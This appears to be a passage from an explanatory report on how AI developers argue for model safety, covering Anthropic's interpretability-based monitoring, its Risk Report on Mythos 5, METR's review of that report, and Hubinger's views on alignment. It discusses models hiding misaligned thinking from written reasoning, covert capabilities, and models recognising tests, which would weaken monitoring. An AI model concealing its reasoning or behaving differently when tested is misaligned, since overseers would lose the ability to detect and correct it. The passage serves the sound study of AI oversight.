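Anthropic's interpretability team has come to a position close to Nanda's. In December 2026, Lindsey described its two main practical aims as monitoring models for misaligned thinking that they don't put into words and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Such monitoring becomes more necessary as models' written reasoning becomes a less complete record of their thinking. The team also continues basic research into how models think and how training generalises. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved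 difficult to produce, but translating activations into text has gone better. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitoring, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

A company that can't prove what goals its models have must argue for their safety in other ways. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that Mythos 5 and another model are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considered it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

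Part of the case rests on experience with earlier Claude models, which is sensible evidence as long as new models resemble old ones. Anthropic says in the report's limitations that capabilities and dispositions might change suddenly with scale, and that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version made them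 think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions while the company was checking it. The reviewers therefore did not independently examine the models, but they did identify what the present level of safety mostly depends on.

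In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic's Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2025) considered most current language models fairly well aligned but was very worried about future ones. METR's main reason for thinking the risk low would no longer apply to more capable models, and its reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.
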